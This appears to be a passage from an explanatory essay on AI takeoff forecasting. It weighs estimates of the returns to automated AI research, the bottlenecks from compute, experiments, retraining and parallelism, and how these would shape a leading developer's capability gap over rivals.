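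Automation might also make secrets easier to keep. In the LessWrong discussion, Kokotajlo argued that the number of people with sensitive knowledge would drop to zero, leaving nobody for a rival to recruit. But a leader that published its methods or sold rivals access to its best AI would help them accelerate.

Copying can shorten the time lag without stopping the capability gap from growing. If a follower could reproduce every advance one month after the leader made it (τ = 1 month), and s were 0.39, the leader's efficiency would still go from 1.1 times the follower's at the start to 2.8 times after 17 months. Copying would have to speed up as much as research did to keep the gap constant.

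### When the leader runs out of improvements

A follower can quickly catch a leader that has reached the limits of software. Suppose that, in the example with s at 0.39, the best possible software is 512 times as efficient as the software at the start. The leader reaches that limit just after month 17, when its software is 14 times as efficient as the follower's. The ratio falls to 7.5 after one more month and 3.3 after two, and the follower catches up after three. The gap closes fastest at the end because the follower's progress is still speeding up, while the leader's has stopped.

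If the slowdown were gradual, the gap would start shrinking earlier but close more slowly. The gap shrinks whenever the follower's software is growing by a larger percentage than the leader's, and this begins within τ months of the leader's fastest growth. In Davidson and Houlden's median case, r drops below 1 after software has covered only a sixth of the distance to its limits, so the gap would peak while most of the possible improvement still lay ahead.

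In the same case, software progress stays between 8 and 12 times its old pace until the gap peaks. At that peak, a follower three months behind would therefore lag by two to three years of software progress at the old pace, or 12 to 18 months of overall AI progress in their model.

A follower with fewer chips would take longer to catch up. If it had half the leader's compute and λ were 1, it would reach the 512-fold limit in month 35, giving the leader 17 months with better software. Even after that, the leader could run the same software on twice as many chips.

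A temporary lead in software could still have lasting effects. In the LessWrong discussion, Davidson pointed out that once the software explosion ended, countries that had been behind would have access to roughly equally good AI. If building factories and robots took many more years, they might have time to catch up. Kokotajlo agreed that this was possible if the industrial buildup came after the software explosion, but he expected the two to overlap. He thought that by the time a follower had closed a six-month gap in software, the leader might already own more than half of the world's productive economy. Davidson thought that would require factories and robots to multiply extremely quickly, and was unsure whether they could double in less than three months so soon after the software explosion.

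## How large are the returns to AI research?

No developer has fully automated its research, so nobody can measure r under full automation, which is the case that matters here. Researchers instead estimate r from periods when people did most of the work, dividing the growth of software efficiency by the growth of research input. If efficiency doubled six times while research input doubled four times, r is 1.5.

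Published central estimates range from about 0.8 to 4. Most are close to 1, the point at which progress switches from slowing to accelerating, and nearly every interval includes values above and below 1.

### Dividing one growth rate by another

The division works because, in the growth equation, steady growth in research effort E eventually makes software efficiency A grow λ/β times as fast:

> r = λ/β = growth rate of A ÷ growth rate of E

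The current line of estimates starts with *Estimating Idea Production* by Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024), which compares this simple division with more elaborate statistical methods. They consider the division good enough for a rough figure but warn that it can mislead when λ is small, because growth then takes a long time to settle. Until it does, the ratio partly reflects where the field started.

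Nobody can observe either growth rate directly. Researchers usually measure efficiency by how much less compute it takes to reach a fixed score on a test. They measure research effort by counting papers, authors, employees or money.

Even a long record can leave the returns to research uncertain. Erdil and colleagues looked at the whole US economy from 1948 to 2014, when productivity grew by 1.41% a year and research input by 5.15%, which gives an r of about 0.27. But the two series rose so closely together that 67 years of data were only about as useful as three for telling λ and β apart. The fit couldn't even rule out a λ of zero, which would mean that extra researchers had no effect. There are good reasons to believe that research causes progress, but this fit doesn't establish it, and the records for AI are much shorter.

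For computer chess, they used the strength ratings of successive versions of Stockfish, a free chess program, from 2013 to 2024. They converted the ratings into compute savings, counting a gain of about 99 points as a doubling of efficiency. This gave an r of 0.83. They also estimated r for several other kinds of software. Eth and Davidson list the central values as 1.4 for image recognition, 1.6 for reinforcement learning (training by trial and error), 1.1 for linear programming and 3.5 for programs that solve logic problems.

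### The published estimates

Ho and Whitfill estimated r in two ways in 2025. The first used the number of published papers as research input, and gave central estimates above 1 for computer vision, reinforcement learning and language models. The second used OpenAI's staff, which grew about 2.3-fold a year, and its spending on compute, which grew about 3.7-fold. They guessed that compute made up two thirds of research spending, so their combined measure of research input grew about 3.2-fold a year. Software efficiency grew about threefold a year, implying an r of 0.96, half the paper-based estimate for language models.

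Cunningham and colleagues estimate r at about 1 in a similar way. They take efficiency, staff and experimental compute to be roughly tripling each year, so the result doesn't depend on how a developer divides its spending between staff and experiments. But they also cite an estimate that efficiency across all AI software grows tenfold a year, which would make r 2.1.

| Estimate | Field | Data | Central r | Interval |
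|---|---|---|---|---|
| Erdil and colleagues | Computer chess | Stockfish's strength ratings | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 |
| Erdil and colleagues | Computer vision | Training efficiency and number of researchers | 1.4 | 0.8–2.4 |
| Eth and Davidson | AI software in general | Efficiency and researcher growth in several fields, adjusted by judgement | 1 to 4, or 0.5 to 2 with fixed chips | none |
| Davidson and Houlden | AI software after full automation | The computer vision value, adjusted by judgement | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 |
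| Ho and Whitfill | Computer vision | Training efficiency and number of papers | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Language models | Training efficiency and number of papers | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Language models | Training efficiency, and OpenAI's staff and compute | 0.96 | none |
| Cunningham and colleagues | Language models | Training efficiency, staff and experimental compute | about 1 | none |
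| Tadepalli | Mostly language models | Mostly the cost of running models, and staff at leading developers | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 |

The estimates in the table are not all independent. Several use the same efficiency measurements, and Davidson and Houlden start from Erdil and colleagues' value for computer vision. Only chess has a central value clearly below 1, and it is probably the least informative case for language models.

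Small differences in r greatly change how quickly progress accelerates. If λ is 1 and software follows the standard growth equation, software efficiency must double about 51 times for progress to become ten times as fast when r is 1.07, but only seven times when r is 1.89. Fifty-one doublings is an improvement of about 15 orders of magnitude, nearly all the improvement that Davidson and Houlden's most generous estimate allows before software reaches its limits. The feedback loop would therefore add little to the speed and the capability gap that automation itself creates if r is 1.07, but it could soon account for most of both if r is 1.89.

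### How much of an estimate is judgement?

Davidson and Houlden set out every step between the measured value for computer vision and the 1.2 in their simulation:

| Adjustment | Reason | r afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| None | Measured value for computer vision | 1.4 |
| Multiply by 2 | More efficient training also makes AI more capable | 2.8 |
| Multiply by 1.45 | The data leave out improvements made after the main training run | 4 |
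| Reduce by a quarter | Compute for experiments would stop growing | 3 |
| Multiply by 9/16 | Researchers could no longer pick up easy gains at each new scale of hardware | 1.7 |
| Subtract 0.5 | Returns will probably fall before full automation arrives | 1.2 |

The upward adjustments nearly triple the measured value, and the downward ones then divide it by more than three. The result is close to the measured value only because the adjustments happen to cancel. Accepting only the upward adjustments would give an estimate of 4, and accepting only the downward ones would give an estimate well below 1.

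Some of the steps are based on evidence. For the doubling, small machine-learning experiments suggested a factor of 1.7 and studies of human productivity suggested 2.5. The 9/16 comes from two estimates of how quickly efficiency doubles in image recognition. OpenAI found 16 months at a fixed level of performance, while Epoch AI found nine months with a method that also counts gains at larger scales. The final interval of 0.4 to 3.6 is just the central value divided and multiplied by three.

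Eth and Davidson had made much the same argument a few months earlier. They also made a broader estimate using algorithms of all kinds. The typical algorithm for large datasets became 28% more efficient each year, while the number of programmers and computer science graduates in the US grew by about 7%. Dividing the first rate by the second gives an r of about 4, but they warn against taking this figure seriously because most of those programmers were not working on improving algorithms.

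### Measuring efficiency and capability separately

Tadepalli estimates the efficiency returns and the capability returns separately, since an explosion requires both to be above 1.

Efficiency here means research output per unit of compute on the tasks that AI can already do. Capability means the share of research tasks that AI can do at all. If a model writes better code with the same compute, that counts as a gain in efficiency. So Tadepalli still treats quality and quantity as interchangeable within a task, which is easier to accept than assuming this across all research.

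Tadepalli averages four measurements of efficiency growth. The research input is the number of staff at leading developers, which has grown about 2.4-fold a year since late 2022. The last column shows what r would be if it were calculated from each measurement alone.

| What researchers measured | Improvement per year | Weight | r on its own |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of running openly available models at a fixed score on graduate-level science questions, after allowing for cheaper hardware | 3.2-fold | 1/2 | 1.36 |
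| Compute needed to train a language model to a fixed level | 2.7-fold | 1/6 | 1.15 |
| Compute needed to train an image-recognition model to a fixed level | 2.5-fold | 1/6 | 1.07 |
| Language-model improvements that help equally at every scale | 1.1-fold | 1/6 | 0.10 |

The weighted average is about 2.5-fold a year, which gives efficiency returns of 1.07. The last row, the outlier, comes from experiments that retrained older models with and without particular innovations and found that most of the gains since 2012 depended on scale. Without that row, and with its weight split between the other two training measures, the efficiency returns would be 1.24. The choice of measurements therefore changes the estimate by more than the difference between 1.07 and 1.

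### Turning time horizons into a share of tasks

Capability is harder to measure because nobody has published a full list of AI research tasks showing which ones AI can do. Tadepalli infers the share of these tasks that AI can do from time horizons, a measure that the evaluation nonprofit METR developed.

METR times skilled people on a set of software and research tasks, runs AI models on the same tasks, and fits a curve showing how each model's success rate falls as tasks take people longer. A model's time horizon is the task length at which its curve crosses 50%. The horizon of the leading models has doubled about every 131 days since 2023.

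Getting from a length of time to a share of research takes four steps:

1. Rank research tasks by how long they take a human expert.
2. Assume that a model can do every task shorter than its horizon and none that are longer.
3. Weight tasks by the time they take, so that a ten-hour task counts as much as ten one-hour tasks. The automated share is then the fraction of all working hours that goes into tasks below the horizon.
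4. Assume that long tasks follow a Pareto distribution, in which each doubling of the horizon automates the same fraction of the remaining human work.

Tadepalli estimates that fraction at about 60%, based on the human completion times for METR's tasks. If people still had to do half the work when the horizon was four hours, they would have to do 20% at eight hours and 8% at sixteen, and their share would keep shrinking without reaching zero.

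At the recent pace, the horizon doubles 2.8 times a year. Part of that growth comes from larger training runs, which a software-only explosion wouldn't have. Tadepalli attributes 46% of the growth to software, or about 1.3 doublings a year, which is enough to cut the human share by roughly 70%.

The remaining human tasks limit research output. How quickly that limit rises as the human share shrinks depends on σ, the elasticity of substitution between tasks. Nobody has measured σ for AI research, so Tadepalli uses 0.61, a value from an economic model of AI automation. With that value, the limit rises about 11-fold, or 3.45 doublings, each time cumulative research input doubles, so the capability returns are 3.45.

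The distribution of task lengths is the least reliable part of this estimate. Only 96 of METR's tasks had suitable human timings, only 15 of those took more than four hours, and the longest took 18.5 hours. If Tadepalli had fitted the distribution to all tasks longer than one hour, each doubling of the horizon would have automated only 30% of the remaining work, and the estimated capability returns would have dropped to about 1.4.

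METR also built these tasks as a test, with clear goals, automatic scoring and little of the context that real work involves. The share of long tasks depends partly on how many METR had the resources to time. Real programming jobs from open-source projects give a higher estimate of the capability return, but the organisers of that study asked for jobs of at most two hours, so the results provide little evidence about longer jobs.

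The 50% threshold matters little for estimating returns, because the calculation uses only the growth rate and METR found the same doubling time when it required 80% success. Succeeding half the time is still far from doing the job, so a stricter threshold would put automation at a later date.

### What the 49% means

In each of 200,000 simulations, Tadepalli drew six inputs, including efficiency growth and staff growth, at random from ranges meant to cover the published evidence. The efficiency returns fell between 0.45 and 2.52 in 95% of the simulations, and the capability returns fell between 0.60 and 8.22 equally often. Both were above 1 in 49% of the simulations, only the capability returns in 37%, only the efficiency returns in 7%, and neither in 7%.

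The 49% figure is the share of draws that meet both conditions, given the input ranges, and Tadepalli warns against reading it as the probability of an explosion. Wider or narrower ranges, or different weights for the four efficiency measurements, would change it. Tadepalli adds that the data are too noisy to support a precise probability even if the model were right.

Efficiency was the weaker of the two in 80% of the simulations, so that finding is more robust. Efficiency growth is also the largest source of uncertainty about whether both conditions hold. Learning its true value would remove 45% of that uncertainty, while learning all five other inputs would remove 24%. None of the simulations in the fifth with the slowest efficiency growth met both conditions, compared with 85% of those in the fifth with the fastest.

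At the central estimates, lowering the efficiency returns by about 6% would prevent an explosion in the model.

Tadepalli's model covers only the compute that runs automated researchers. It leaves out the compute for experiments, a shortage of which could stop an explosion even if both returns were high. An explosion could be more likely if AI became better than any human at choosing which ideas to pursue, but the model would count this only as greater efficiency on that task. And because people always keep some share of the work in the model, it can't describe what happens after full automation, which is where Davidson and Houlden's simulation begins.

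### Which way are the estimates wrong?

The most serious bias comes from compute. The number of chips grew rapidly during the years the data cover, and Chan and colleagues argue that this pushes estimates of r upward. Some of the progress credited to researchers may have happened only because they had more chips to experiment on. One reason to expect this, according to Josephson's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities*, is that the algorithmic improvements that help most at large scale also take the most compute to find and check.

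Researchers make corrections of similar size for a fixed supply of chips. Eth and Davidson halve their estimate. Davidson and Houlden make two reductions that together lower r from 4 to 1.7, a cut of nearly 60%. Ho and Whitfill show that r falls by two thirds if compute accounts for two thirds of research input and researchers can partly make up for a lack of it. That would put all of their estimates of r below 1. Researchers disagree mostly about whether to raise the estimate for other reasons before making this correction.

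One such reason is that most of the data leave out improvements made after the main training run, such as fine-tuning, better prompts, and software that lets a model use tools. Eth and Davidson report that a single innovation of this kind often improves performance as much as a fivefold increase in training compute, at least on particular tasks. Omitting these improvements makes the estimate of r too low, and Eth and Davidson think correcting for them could raise it by up to a factor of two.

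Counting papers or authors in a single field misses ideas from other fields, which probably biases r downward too. The number of researchers in a new field grows faster than the number in all the fields it draws on, so counting only the new field overstates how quickly research input has grown. Erdil and colleagues point out that the problem is worst when a field is young.

In Tadepalli's figures, r varies widely with the choice of input. It is 1.07 when the input is staff at the leading developers, and adding those developers' compute for experiments lowers it to 0.80. Using research and engineering staff across the whole AI sector instead would raise r to 4.4, because their number has grown by only about 23% a year. Neither extreme is obviously right. Ideas from outside the leading developers count, but many may not work at the scale of the largest models.

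Staff numbers also leave out the work that AI already does. Cunningham and colleagues cite OpenAI's July 2026 statement that the share of its research compute going to internal AI coding had grown 100-fold in six months. If AI now contributes a lot of research effort, input has been growing faster than the number of employees, and estimates from recent years that count only people overstate the returns to research.

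The effect of using training efficiency in place of inference efficiency is less clear. Training efficiency is about how much compute it takes to make a model, and inference efficiency is about how much it takes to run one. Most estimates measure training efficiency, but inference efficiency determines how many AI researchers can run on a given stock of chips. Chan and colleagues say that nobody knows how similar the returns to the two are, and that a proper estimate would include both.

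Tadepalli's numbers are mildly reassuring on this point, since the two kinds of efficiency have improved at similar rates, 3.2-fold and 2.7-fold a year. Using raw prices would lead to a very different conclusion, because the price of running a model at a fixed level of ability has fallen between 9-fold and 900-fold a year, depending on the test. But those prices also reflect cheaper hardware, commercial decisions, and the practice of spending more on training to get a small model that is cheap to run.

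The sizes of these biases are unknown, so they can't be added up. But for an explosion on fixed chips, the upward bias from compute deserves the most weight, because past researchers benefited from a growing supply of chips, which this scenario rules out.

### Could experiments settle it?

Ho and Whitfill think that researchers have already learned most of what they can from the existing data, and propose experiments instead. One would retrain models on older and newer training data to measure how much software progress comes from better data. If most of it does, they would consider an explosion less likely. Another would give researchers randomly chosen compute budgets and compare how much they discover, which would show how strongly progress depends on experiments. A third would test whether algorithms that work in small training runs still work in large ones. If they usually do, a developer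 could learn a lot from small experiments.

The main objection is that testing an idea at the scale of the largest models takes as much compute as training one of them, so only a few companies could do it. Ho and Whitfill accept this, and also that researchers might interpret good data with a bad model. Cunningham and colleagues suggest cheaper alternatives. AI agents could take the place of the human researchers, or research managers could estimate in a survey how much more progress they would make with twice the staff, twice the compute, or both. The survey would be easy to run, but it would collect opinions about situations that few managers have experienced.

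Another objection is that these experiments test the wrong thing. Ordinary machine-learning research may already have produced much of the same evidence, and it might be more useful to study which research tasks AI still can't do and why. For example, AI may need too many examples or may not keep learning on the job.

An experiment with random budgets could measure how much faster progress becomes when a team gets more people or more compute, which is λ and the balance between the two inputs. But even a well-run experiment wouldn't measure r by itself, because r also depends on how quickly ideas get harder to find, and that only becomes visible after software has improved many times over. Researchers could combine the experimental λ with the historical ratio to work out β. Knowing β would be useful because r alone doesn't determine how quickly progress accelerates or how quickly a leader's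 capability gap grows.

Developers could supply some of the missing evidence without running experiments. Outside estimates of how much compute they used to train their models have been uncertain since 2024, and there are almost no public figures on how much they spend running AI for research. Cunningham and colleagues ask developers to publish both. The training figures would help researchers estimate more precisely how fast efficiency is growing, which is the input that matters most in Tadepalli's simulations.

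## Would scarce compute or slow experiments stop the acceleration?

AI researchers test ideas mostly by training models, which takes chips. In a software-only explosion, the number of automated researchers could grow a thousandfold while the number of chips stayed the same. Each researcher would then have a thousandth as many chips for experiments as before.

How much scarce compute matters depends on how well careful thought can replace experiments. Researchers who are short of chips can choose their experiments better, run smaller ones, or stop unpromising ones early. Sceptics of an explosion think these savings would soon run out. Experiments also take time, and extra chips can't always make them faster.

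### Research output with a thousand times the researchers

Economists describe the trade-off between two inputs with a constant-elasticity production function. For AI research it is:

> E = [γ · C^((σ−1)/σ) + (1−γ) · L^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1))

E is research effort, as in the growth equation, but it now combines research compute, C, with research labour, L. The weight γ (gamma) sets how much compute counts. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily labour can replace compute. If σ is 1, the formula becomes C^γ · L^(1−γ).

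The table holds compute fixed, gives both inputs equal weight, and shows how many times larger research effort becomes when labour grows.

| σ | 10 times the labour | 1,000 times | 1,000,000 times | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (no substitution) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.7 | 2.4 | 4.5 | 5.0 | 5 |
| 0.83 | 2.8 | 10 | 24 | 32 |
| 1 | 3.2 | 32 | 1,000 | none |
| 2.58 | 4.6 | 330 | 320,000 | none |

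If σ is below 1, adding researchers can increase research only up to a limit. When σ is 0.7, a thousand times as many researchers do only 4.5 times as much research, and even an unlimited number would do only five times as much.

Ideas also keep getting harder to find, so progress slows once research effort is close to its ceiling. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, work out when acceleration could continue without end. If σ is above 1, r has to be above 1, as before, and if σ is exactly 1, r multiplied by labour's weight has to be above 1. If σ is below 1, ideas would have to get easier to find as software improved. They consider this implausible, because human researchers alone could then cause an explosion.

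Progress could still accelerate for a while with σ below 1, as long as a 1% increase in labour raises research effort by more than 1/r per cent. If labour and compute have equal weights, the increase in effort starts at 0.5% and shrinks as labour grows relative to compute. If r is 3 when labour and compute are counted together, acceleration lasts until labour has grown about fivefold with σ at 0.7, or 32-fold with σ at 0.83.

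But automation could add far more researchers than that all at once. After a thousandfold jump in labour, another 1% raises research effort by only 0.05% if σ is 0.7, so r would have to be above 20 for progress to accelerate further. If σ is 0.83, r would have to be above 5. Nearly all the speed-up would then come from the initial jump in labour. With λ at 1, progress would become 4.5 times as fast at the moment of automation if σ is 0.7, or 10 times as fast if σ is 0.83, and then gradually slow. A tenfold speed-up could still be enough for a fast takeoff.

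### Borrowing a number from factories

Researchers at Epoch AI lacked a good estimate of σ for AI research, so they borrowed one from manufacturing. Oberfield and Raval had estimated in 2014 that the elasticity between labour and capital in US manufacturing was 0.7. The Epoch AI researchers argued that a value this low would make a software-only explosion fizzle out before efficiency had improved tenfold.

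Davidson's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Forethought, 2025) reports that economists' estimates of the elasticity of substitution between labour and capital range from about 0.45 to 0.87. Depending on the estimate, this would cap AI software progress at 2 to 100 times today's pace. Davidson doubts that any of these estimates apply to AI research, because the ratio of labour to capital often varied only about twofold in the underlying data, whereas a software intelligence explosion would change it by several orders of magnitude.

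The data also measure the effect of adding workers to a factory, not of making them smarter or faster. In a survey that Davidson cites, eight AI researchers guessed how much faster a company would make progress if all its researchers were as good as its best one than if they were all median researchers. The median guess was six times.

Factories also become more flexible when they have time to reorganise, so long-run estimates of σ tend to be closer to 1. AI researchers might reorganise their work in days or weeks. They could also make progress in several ways, such as learning from small experiments or improving the software around a model, and would need only one that didn't depend heavily on compute. Davidson ranks this as roughly his most important reason.

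Davidson also objects to the low ceilings that these estimates imply. He finds it implausible that unlimited superintelligent researchers could speed up progress by at most tenfold, and he doubts any ceiling below 30-fold. That leads him to a σ between 0.83 and 1. But his view of the ceiling is a judgement, based on conversations with AI researchers and on thinking through what they could do with unlimited help. He acknowledges that a sceptic could accept a low ceiling.

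He concludes that scarce compute probably wouldn't block an explosion in its early stages. He tentatively gives a 10–40% chance that effective training compute could grow at least 100,000-fold within a year without new chips. But even within his range, σ matters fairly early. With a thousand times the labour, research is 32 times as fast if σ is 1 but only 10 times as fast if σ is 0.83.

Another objection is that the formula gives absurd results when applied to the past. Suppose today's AI researchers had only an abacus to compute with. If they assumed a σ of 0.7 and equal weights, they would conclude that no number of modern chips could make their research more than five times as fast. A company with one slow researcher would likewise expect at most a fivefold gain from billions of superintelligent ones.

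Defenders of the formula can reply that equal weights make sense only when neither input is much scarcer than the other. Neither seems much scarcer today, roughly speaking, since AI companies pay very high salaries and also want more chips. If researchers had only an abacus, compute would be so scarce that extra researchers would be worth almost nothing.

Since 2012, compute for AI experiments has grown by about eight orders of magnitude, while research labour has grown by three or four. If σ were well below 1, labour should have become the bottleneck and companies should be spending a shrinking share of their budgets on chips, but that share isn't shrinking. This is strong evidence against a low σ if the relevant input is raw compute, but weaker evidence if the relevant input is the number of experiments close in size to the largest models, which has changed much less.

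### What AI companies' spending shows

Whitfill and Wu estimated σ for AI research itself, using annual data from DeepMind (2014–2024), OpenAI (2016–2024), Anthropic (2022–2024) and DeepSeek (2023–2024).

Whitfill and Wu estimate σ from how companies respond to prices. If compute gets cheaper relative to wages, a company that can easily replace labour with compute will buy much more compute per employee. If wages double relative to the price of compute and the company doubles its compute per employee, σ is 1. If it quadruples its compute per employee, σ is 2. They fitted a line to the logarithms of compute per employee and of wages relative to the price of compute, after allowing for fixed differences between companies. The slope of that line is their estimate of σ.

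They did this both by measuring research compute directly and by dividing a company's research compute by its training compute, to count how many experiments the size of a leading model it could run. They used the second measure because a test on a small model may reveal little about a much larger one, so research may need more compute as models grow.

| | Research compute | Frontier-sized experiments |
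|---|---|---|
| Price relative to wages | Fell | Rose |
| Compute's share of spending | Rose | Rose |
| Estimate of σ | 2.58 | −0.10 |
| Standard error | 0.34 | 0.18 |
| Meaning | Labour easily replaces compute | Labour can't replace experiments |

A negative σ is impossible in their model, but −0.10 is statistically indistinguishable from zero.

The same spending supports opposite conclusions, depending on which input is relevant. Each calculation became cheaper, but training runs grew so much that an experiment the size of a leading model became more expensive, even relative to wages. If the relevant input is raw compute, companies were switching to something that had become cheap, but if it is experiments of that size, they were paying more for something they couldn't replace.

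The data can't show which measure is right. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research compute, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute, based on a report about OpenAI's spending in 2024. This assumption keeps the number of frontier-sized experiments constant, and they warn that it could make the estimate of −0.10 badly wrong.

Cunningham and colleagues cite a very different split for OpenAI in 2024, with 90% of research and development compute going to experiments and 10% to final training runs. A wrong ratio wouldn't matter if it had stayed constant, but nobody has shown that it did. A σ of zero, which means researchers can't substitute for experiments at all, is also hard to reconcile with companies' continued hiring. If the number of experiments was constant, companies would eventually have gained nothing from hiring more researchers.

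The estimate of 2.58 has problems too. Allowing for the size of training runs completely changes the result, which shouldn't happen if raw compute is the right measure. The estimate also doesn't account for better software reducing the compute each experiment needs. A rough correction, which assumes that efficiency doubles every eight months, lowers σ to 0.89, just below 1. Cunningham and colleagues call the findings inconclusive, which seems right because the results range from easy substitution to none.

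### Could better software replace extra chips?

If software becomes twice as efficient, a developer can run twice as many experiments on models of the same capability. Davidson argues that this undermines the sceptics' argument, which assumes that an essential input is fixed. If labour and experiments both double, research effort doubles whatever the value of σ, and progress accelerates if r is above 1. But if the number of experiments grows more slowly than research labour and σ is low, experiments will limit the rate of progress.

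A sceptic could argue that only experiments near the size of the largest models count. Better software doesn't increase their number, because a fixed share of the chips is still only enough for the same number of full-sized runs. Davidson replies that the number of such experiments the world could run has fallen significantly over the past ten years, because training runs grew faster than the supply of chips. Algorithmic progress didn't slow down during that time. If the growing number of researchers made up for the fall in experiments, labour can partly replace experiments.

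A developer could also stop making its models more capable for a while and use better software to train them with less compute, which would free chips for more experiments. How long this would work depends on how much researchers can learn from models that are no longer at the frontier.

Another model treats the two benefits of better software separately:

> growth rate of A = (A^a · C)^κ · (A^d · L)^λ / A^β

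C is now the fixed amount of computing power for experiments, and L is the fixed amount for automated researchers. The exponent a measures how much software improvements increase the number of useful experiments, and d measures how much they increase the researchers' output. The exponents κ (kappa) and λ measure how strongly progress responds to useful experiments and to the researchers' output, respectively. Progress accelerates if aκ + dλ is larger than β.

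Suppose κ and λ are both 0.5. If software improves experiments and researchers in equal proportion, so that a (for experiments) and d (for researchers) are both 1, progress accelerates when β is below 1. If software doesn't help with experiments at all, β has to be below 0.5. The most important unknown is d, because better AI software did little to improve researchers in the past.

This model multiplies the inputs, which amounts to assuming that σ is 1, so it can't show whether compute imposes a ceiling. It does show why the production function alone can't answer the question. That function describes how much research a developer does with given inputs, whereas an explosion depends on how much each discovery improves those inputs for the next round.

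### Improvements that appear only at large scale

Small experiments are less useful if the best discoveries help only large models. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) found this effect negligible in data on past models and attributed most of the gains to changes that help at every scale. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) reached the opposite conclusion through experiments.

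Researchers tried to explain an earlier estimate that better algorithms made language models 22,000 times as efficient to train between 2012 and 2023. They removed individual improvements from small models and measured how much more compute the models needed to perform equally well. Together, the improvements they tested reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of 10. When they included published estimates for other improvements, the total reduction was still less than a factor of 100.

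Gundlach and colleagues then compared two designs at different sizes, the LSTM, a common language-model design before 2017, and the Transformer, which replaced it. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the Transformer to reach a low level of performance, and 29 times as much to reach a higher level. Extending the trend to the compute that notable models typically used in 2023, which was less than the largest models used, gives an early type of Transformer a 352-fold advantage.

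A better balance between model size and training data adds another factor of 3.7. Together, these two changes account for 88% of the explained gains, measured on a logarithmic scale. The explained gains total 3,360-fold, so part of the 22,000-fold estimate remains unexplained.

The 352-fold figure is uncertain because it extrapolates to 2023 scale from models with at most 29 million parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), so a small error in the trend would make a large difference. The LSTMs might also have performed better with better tuning. The experiments leave out newer methods, such as training models to reason at length. The finding of modest gains at small scale is more reliable because it doesn't depend on the extrapolation.

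If the trend is right, much of what looked like a steady flow of new ideas came from using a few old ideas with more compute. A developer with a fixed supply of chips would keep the gains it already had but get no further progress from this source. It could also miss discoveries because, as Gundlach and colleagues point out, an algorithm that helps large models might look unimpressive, or even harmful, in a small test. The developer could avoid this by testing every idea at full size, but it could then test very few.

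Cunningham and colleagues illustrate the danger with an extreme case:

> capability = min(A, T) · T

T is training compute, and A is the quality of the algorithms. Better algorithms raise capability until A equals T, and after that capability can't rise without more compute. If T is 100, for example, raising A from 50 to 100 doubles capability, but raising it from 100 to a million has no effect on capability.

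They also suggest that the past may be a poor guide. Companies may have found algorithms that favour large scale because they expected more chips every year. Researchers with a fixed supply of chips would have reason to look for ways to get more from small training runs, as academic labs already do to some extent. Nobody knows how much they would gain. Scale dependence would stop the acceleration if most of the remaining improvements needed larger training runs, and would otherwise lower r.

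### Waiting for training runs

Training a leading model from scratch can take months, no matter how many automated researchers a developer has. In *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Forethought, 2025), Davidson concludes that retraining would delay the acceleration but not stop it. A developer can use some efficiency gains to shorten training instead of improving the model. For example, if software becomes twice as efficient, the developer can train an equally good model in half the time.

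Training time could delay an explosion substantially. In Davidson's simulation, an explosion takes about three times as long, and more than ten months in total, if the initial training run lasts 100 days. If the initial run lasts 30 days, it takes about twice as long, and more than seven months in total. Only very extreme assumptions make it shorter.

Training times probably can't shrink towards zero. If they can't, Ord's result implies that growth can't become infinite by a fixed date, because only a finite number of generations can finish before then and each adds a finite improvement.

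But progress can still accelerate. Suppose software efficiency starts at 1, each generation takes three months, and each adds the square of the current efficiency. Over five generations, efficiency rises to 2, 6, 42, 1,806 and about 3.3 million. A continuous version of the same equation would reach infinity after three months. With separate generations, efficiency is still finite after 15 months, but each generation improves it by a larger percentage than the last.

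For growth to become infinite, generation times also have to shrink quickly enough. If they are 6 months, 3 months, 1.5 months and so on, infinitely many generations fit into a year. If they are 6, 3, 2, 1.5 months and so on, with the nth generation taking 6/n months, the total time grows without limit.

Ord expects the time between AI generations to reach a minimum. An AI can rewrite the software around a model in seconds, but that improves only a small part of the system and would probably soon stop helping. Designing better training methods takes months. If each generation then brings the same percentage improvement, the minimum caps the growth rate and progress stops accelerating.

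### Dividing research among millions of AIs

A developer with plenty of chips might still be unable to use all its automated researchers at once. Trammell gives the example of doubling a robot factory's productivity. No number of today's engineers could do it in ten minutes, because they would have to find, install and test improvements over several rounds, and each round would depend on the last. AI experiments have the same problem, because many calculations within a training run have to wait for earlier ones. Extra chips let a developer run more experiments side by side, but only better technology, such as faster chips, shortens each one.

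Coordination is another constraint. Copies of an AI can share code and records instantly, so full automation might bring a large one-time improvement in coordination. But copies of the same model tend to think alike, and Trammell suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have taken longer to advance quantum mechanics than one Einstein and one Bohr.

Better tools raise Trammell's limit on how many researchers can usefully work at once. The effect on an explosion depends on how quickly the limit rises:

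| How quickly the limit rises | Effect |
|---|---|
| At least as fast as research inputs | No effect on the explosion |
| Faster than the level of technology, but slower than research inputs | Acceleration continues, but more slowly |
| Only fast enough for steady exponential growth | Progress may become faster, but doesn't keep accelerating |

Researchers have barely studied this. Trammell proposes giving larger and larger groups of AI agents a fixed time to work on the same well-defined problem, such as speeding up training of NanoGPT, a small language model. The results would show when extra agents started duplicating each other's work and whether better coordination tools helped.

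Cunningham and colleagues describe a related METR test in which an AI agent quickly found cheap ways to speed up NanoGPT's training. Its progress roughly levelled off after a few thousand dollars of spending, while human work kept producing gains for longer, at an estimated cost of about $2,500 for each 1% speed-up. The agent's curve comes from a single run, and the test varied how much METR spent rather than how many agents worked in parallel. The result suggests that spending more on the same agent soon stops helping, but a more capable agent might find improvements that this one missed.

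### What these limits would do to a lead

A limit on the speed of progress also limits the capability gap that a given time lag can produce. Suppose a follower has as many chips as the leader but is three months behind. If σ is 0.7 and the leader can progress at most five times as fast as before, the follower can never be more than 15 months of progress behind at the old pace. If σ is 0.83 and the ceiling is 32-fold, the maximum gap is eight years of progress at that pace.

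Delays affect the lead differently, by giving rivals more time to copy the leader's methods before the explosion is over.

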